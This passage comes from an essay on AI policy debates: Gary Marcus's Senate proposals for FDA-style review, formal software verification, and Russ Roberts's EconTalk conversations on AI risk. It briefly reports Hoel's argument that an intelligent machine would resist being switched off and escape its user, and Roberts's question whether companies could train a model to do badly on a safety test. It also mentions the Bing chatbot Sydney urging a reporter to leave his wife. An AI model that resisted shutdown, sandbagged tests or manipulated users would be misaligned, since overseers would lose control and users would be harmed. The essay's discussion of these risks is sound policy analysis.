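Declining the second statement fits his argument better than signing the first. If the danger comes from mediocre systems that people already use, a pause in training stronger ones removes none of them. A colleague had asked him whether the letter would stir up unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence. The best defence of signing is that a pause would have given governments time to write rules, but the laboratories did not pause.

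On 16 May 2023 Marcus proposed some rules to a US Senate subcommittee. The other two witnesses were Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Marcus told the senators that he loved AI but was increasingly worried (Marcus, 2023, *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms they would make "if you were queen or king for a day" (*Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*). Marcus's first was a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. His second was a nimble agency that would monitor systems in use and could recall them. According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023), Marcus thought the world might eventually need a neutral international body for AI safety, modelled on the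 physics laboratory CERN.

In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), his book on AI policy, Marcus made approval before release part of a larger programme that also included audits after release, legal liability for harm and openness about training data.

### Could AI have an FDA?

A drug company usually tests a new medicine on a small group for safety, then on patients to find a dose that works, and then on a large group against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA weighs the benefits against the risks for a stated use, and it can act later if new harms appear. Marcus most wanted to copy the requirement that the company supply the evidence.

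Approval for a stated use is hard to apply to language models. A pill for high blood pressure has one purpose, and doctors can measure whether it works. The same language model may write a school essay and operate a company's accounts, and there is no placebo to test it against in either case. Developers also change their models constantly, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Marcus's proposed power to recall models would deal with some of this, because an agency could catch problems that a trial had missed. Regulators could also regulate uses instead of models, as the rule for brokers did, which arguably follows more naturally from Marcus's view that access matters more than intelligence.

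Economists have long complained that the FDA holds back good drugs. In 1973 Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago estimated that a 1962 law, which required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Regulators have a reason to be slow, because the victims of a bad drug are much easier to see than the patients who would have lived if the agency had approved a good one sooner. An AI agency would have the same reason. Whether the delay would be bad depends on how much harm the delayed systems would have done, and Marcus and his critics disagree about that.

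Another concern is who would end up running the system. Altman told the same hearing that he favoured licences for powerful models. He headed the leading company, so it is natural to wonder what licences would do to smaller ones. Marcus shared this worry and warned the senators against rules that kept out small firms and achieved little else. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) called the hearing in many ways the highlight of his career, but within a month he was deeply worried by some of the signals from governments.

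The political economist Mike Munger, who made his 52nd appearance on EconTalk in 2026, suggests testing any new government power by replacing the word "government" with the name of the politician you trust least. An agency that can withdraw any AI system in the country does badly on this test, but so does the FDA, which most Americans would keep.

### Machine-checked software

Marcus's older proposal was for higher programming standards, which a company can adopt on its own, without a new agency. The obstacle to the strictest version, formal verification, has been the labour it requires. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

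The labour can be worth it, because a proof can establish things that ordinary testing cannot, such as that no input of a given length will make a program crash with a memory error. Even a 64-byte input has 2⁵¹² possible values, which is too many to test, but a proof covers them all.

Language models could take over much of the work. As with the Riemann proof, a model's mistakes do no harm if a proof checker rejects them, so even an unreliable model could help make other software more reliable. But a proof covers only the property that somebody chose to prove. Knight Capital lost money because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that server began running an old trading function that nobody had removed. A proof of memory safety would not have caught this. To prevent the loss, someone would have had to think to specify that the servers must all run the same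 version, or that the firm must stop trading when its orders exceed some limit.

### Roberts becomes alarmed

Two of Roberts's later guests gave him further reasons to doubt AI. In January 2020 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that machine learning is not much like human learning, and that little of what a machine learns on one task carries over to a slightly different one. In August 2022 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer discussed his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, in which he argues that complex algorithms do well in stable situations with clear rules, such as chess, and badly when the future differs from the past. He also warns against trusting algorithms blindly, so for him, as for Marcus, the limits of AI are part of the danger.

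Roberts himself had become alarmed about AI by 6 March 2023, when he recorded EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), released on 3 April. "You are the first person who has actually caused me to be alarmed", he told Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer. He contrasted Hoel with earlier guests. Bostrom had only prompted him to write a long reply. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, was "not scared at all", and Roberts had also interviewed Marcus, "who's a skeptic".

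Roberts said nothing else about Marcus in nearly an hour and a half, and the remark was only half right. Marcus was sceptical about progress, but in 2014 he had been more worried than Roberts. Roberts did not mention Marcus's argument about faulty programs with too much authority, and nothing in the conversation suggests that Marcus had influenced Roberts's change of mind.

By his own account, Roberts was moved by something closer to a horror story than to an analytical argument. Hoel had written about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney in a long exchange with a New York Times reporter, declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife. Roberts said he had "a bad feeling in the pit of my stomach". He was also struck by Hoel's picture of other human species inviting *Homo sapiens* to join them at the campfire, shortly before those other species died out. He admitted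 that the image came first and made him open to the analytical arguments.

Hoel's main analytical argument was close to Bostrom's. He argued that a very intelligent machine, even one told only to carry a box across a room, has a reason to keep people from switching it off and to get away from its user, who might give it a different task. Roberts remarked that he used to say people could just unplug such a machine.

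Hoel and Marcus drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same chatbot, Sydney, that month. Hoel wrote that "intelligence is the most dangerous thing in the universe". He thought a self-driving car could never be a real threat because all it does is drive, and that Sydney was harmless for now because it was too erratic to follow a plan. Marcus thought an erratic system was dangerous if people gave it enough to do. Hoel better explains how AI might end humanity, while Marcus better explains how a car might hit someone. Only the kind of danger Marcus described had any victims by 2023.

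Roberts kept some of his doubts. He said that in his saner moments he thought of Sydney as just primitive autocomplete, which felt sinister because he was supplying the human story himself. A little later he called this a watershed moment in human existence, admitted that it sounded a bit dramatic, and added, "I'm not sure that's wrong." He also rejected the argument that large expected benefits justify accepting a risk of extinction. Following the writer Nassim Taleb, he thought the aim should be to avoid ruin.

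Roberts was least persuaded about remedies. Hoel suggested a test to make sure no AI became better than every human at everything, and Roberts teasingly asked whether companies couldn't train a model to do badly on it. The same objection applies to Marcus's safety review. Roberts also thought of limiting the size of companies. He called this "a repugnant thought to me" but said he might consider it if the human race was at stake. He was wary of people who would like to control regulation, and he had little faith in the political system's response to existential threats.

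Hoel was more hopeful because only a few rich companies could build the best models, which made them easier to watch. He predicted that Facebook would not release another model to outside researchers. Its parent company, Meta, released one in July and let almost anyone download it.

### Yudkowsky, Cowen and after

On 8 May 2023 Roberts released the EconTalk episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*, in which Yudkowsky insisted that once AI is smarter than people, everyone on earth will die. The next week's guest, the economist Tyler Cowen, argued against this view.

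According to EconTalk's description of the episode, reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. He challenged Yudkowsky and those who share his view to produce a mathematical model of the risk.

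Cowen's request for a model is reasonable, but a model of something that has never happened would depend on guesses about its most important numbers, and Cowen had no model showing that AI was safe. Marcus can meet the request more easily because he warns of harms that people can count, such as phishing messages and invented court cases. Cowen's objection to state power applies to both men. Marcus asked the Senate for a new agency the day after that episode came out.

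Cowen returned to EconTalk in February 2026. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), he wasn't worried about what AI would do to the workplace, and he wanted college classes to devote significant time to using it. By then Roberts's programmes on AI covered a wider range of subjects. On 27 April he released an episode with the policy writer Dean Ball, "Claude, War, and the State of the Republic".

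In November 2026 Roberts asked the biographer Walter Isaacson why people keep building AI when they fear it could doom everyone. This had puzzled him in 2023, when he told Hoel that anyone who thought their work could destroy the human race might want to consider doing something different, though he doubted that people ever show such restraint. According to EconTalk's summary, Isaacson answered that the builders feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. If Isaacson is right, Roberts's preferred remedy, self-restraint by builders, will not work while they compete. That leaves some form of outside control, which Marcus had been asking for since 2023 and Roberts had never much trusted.
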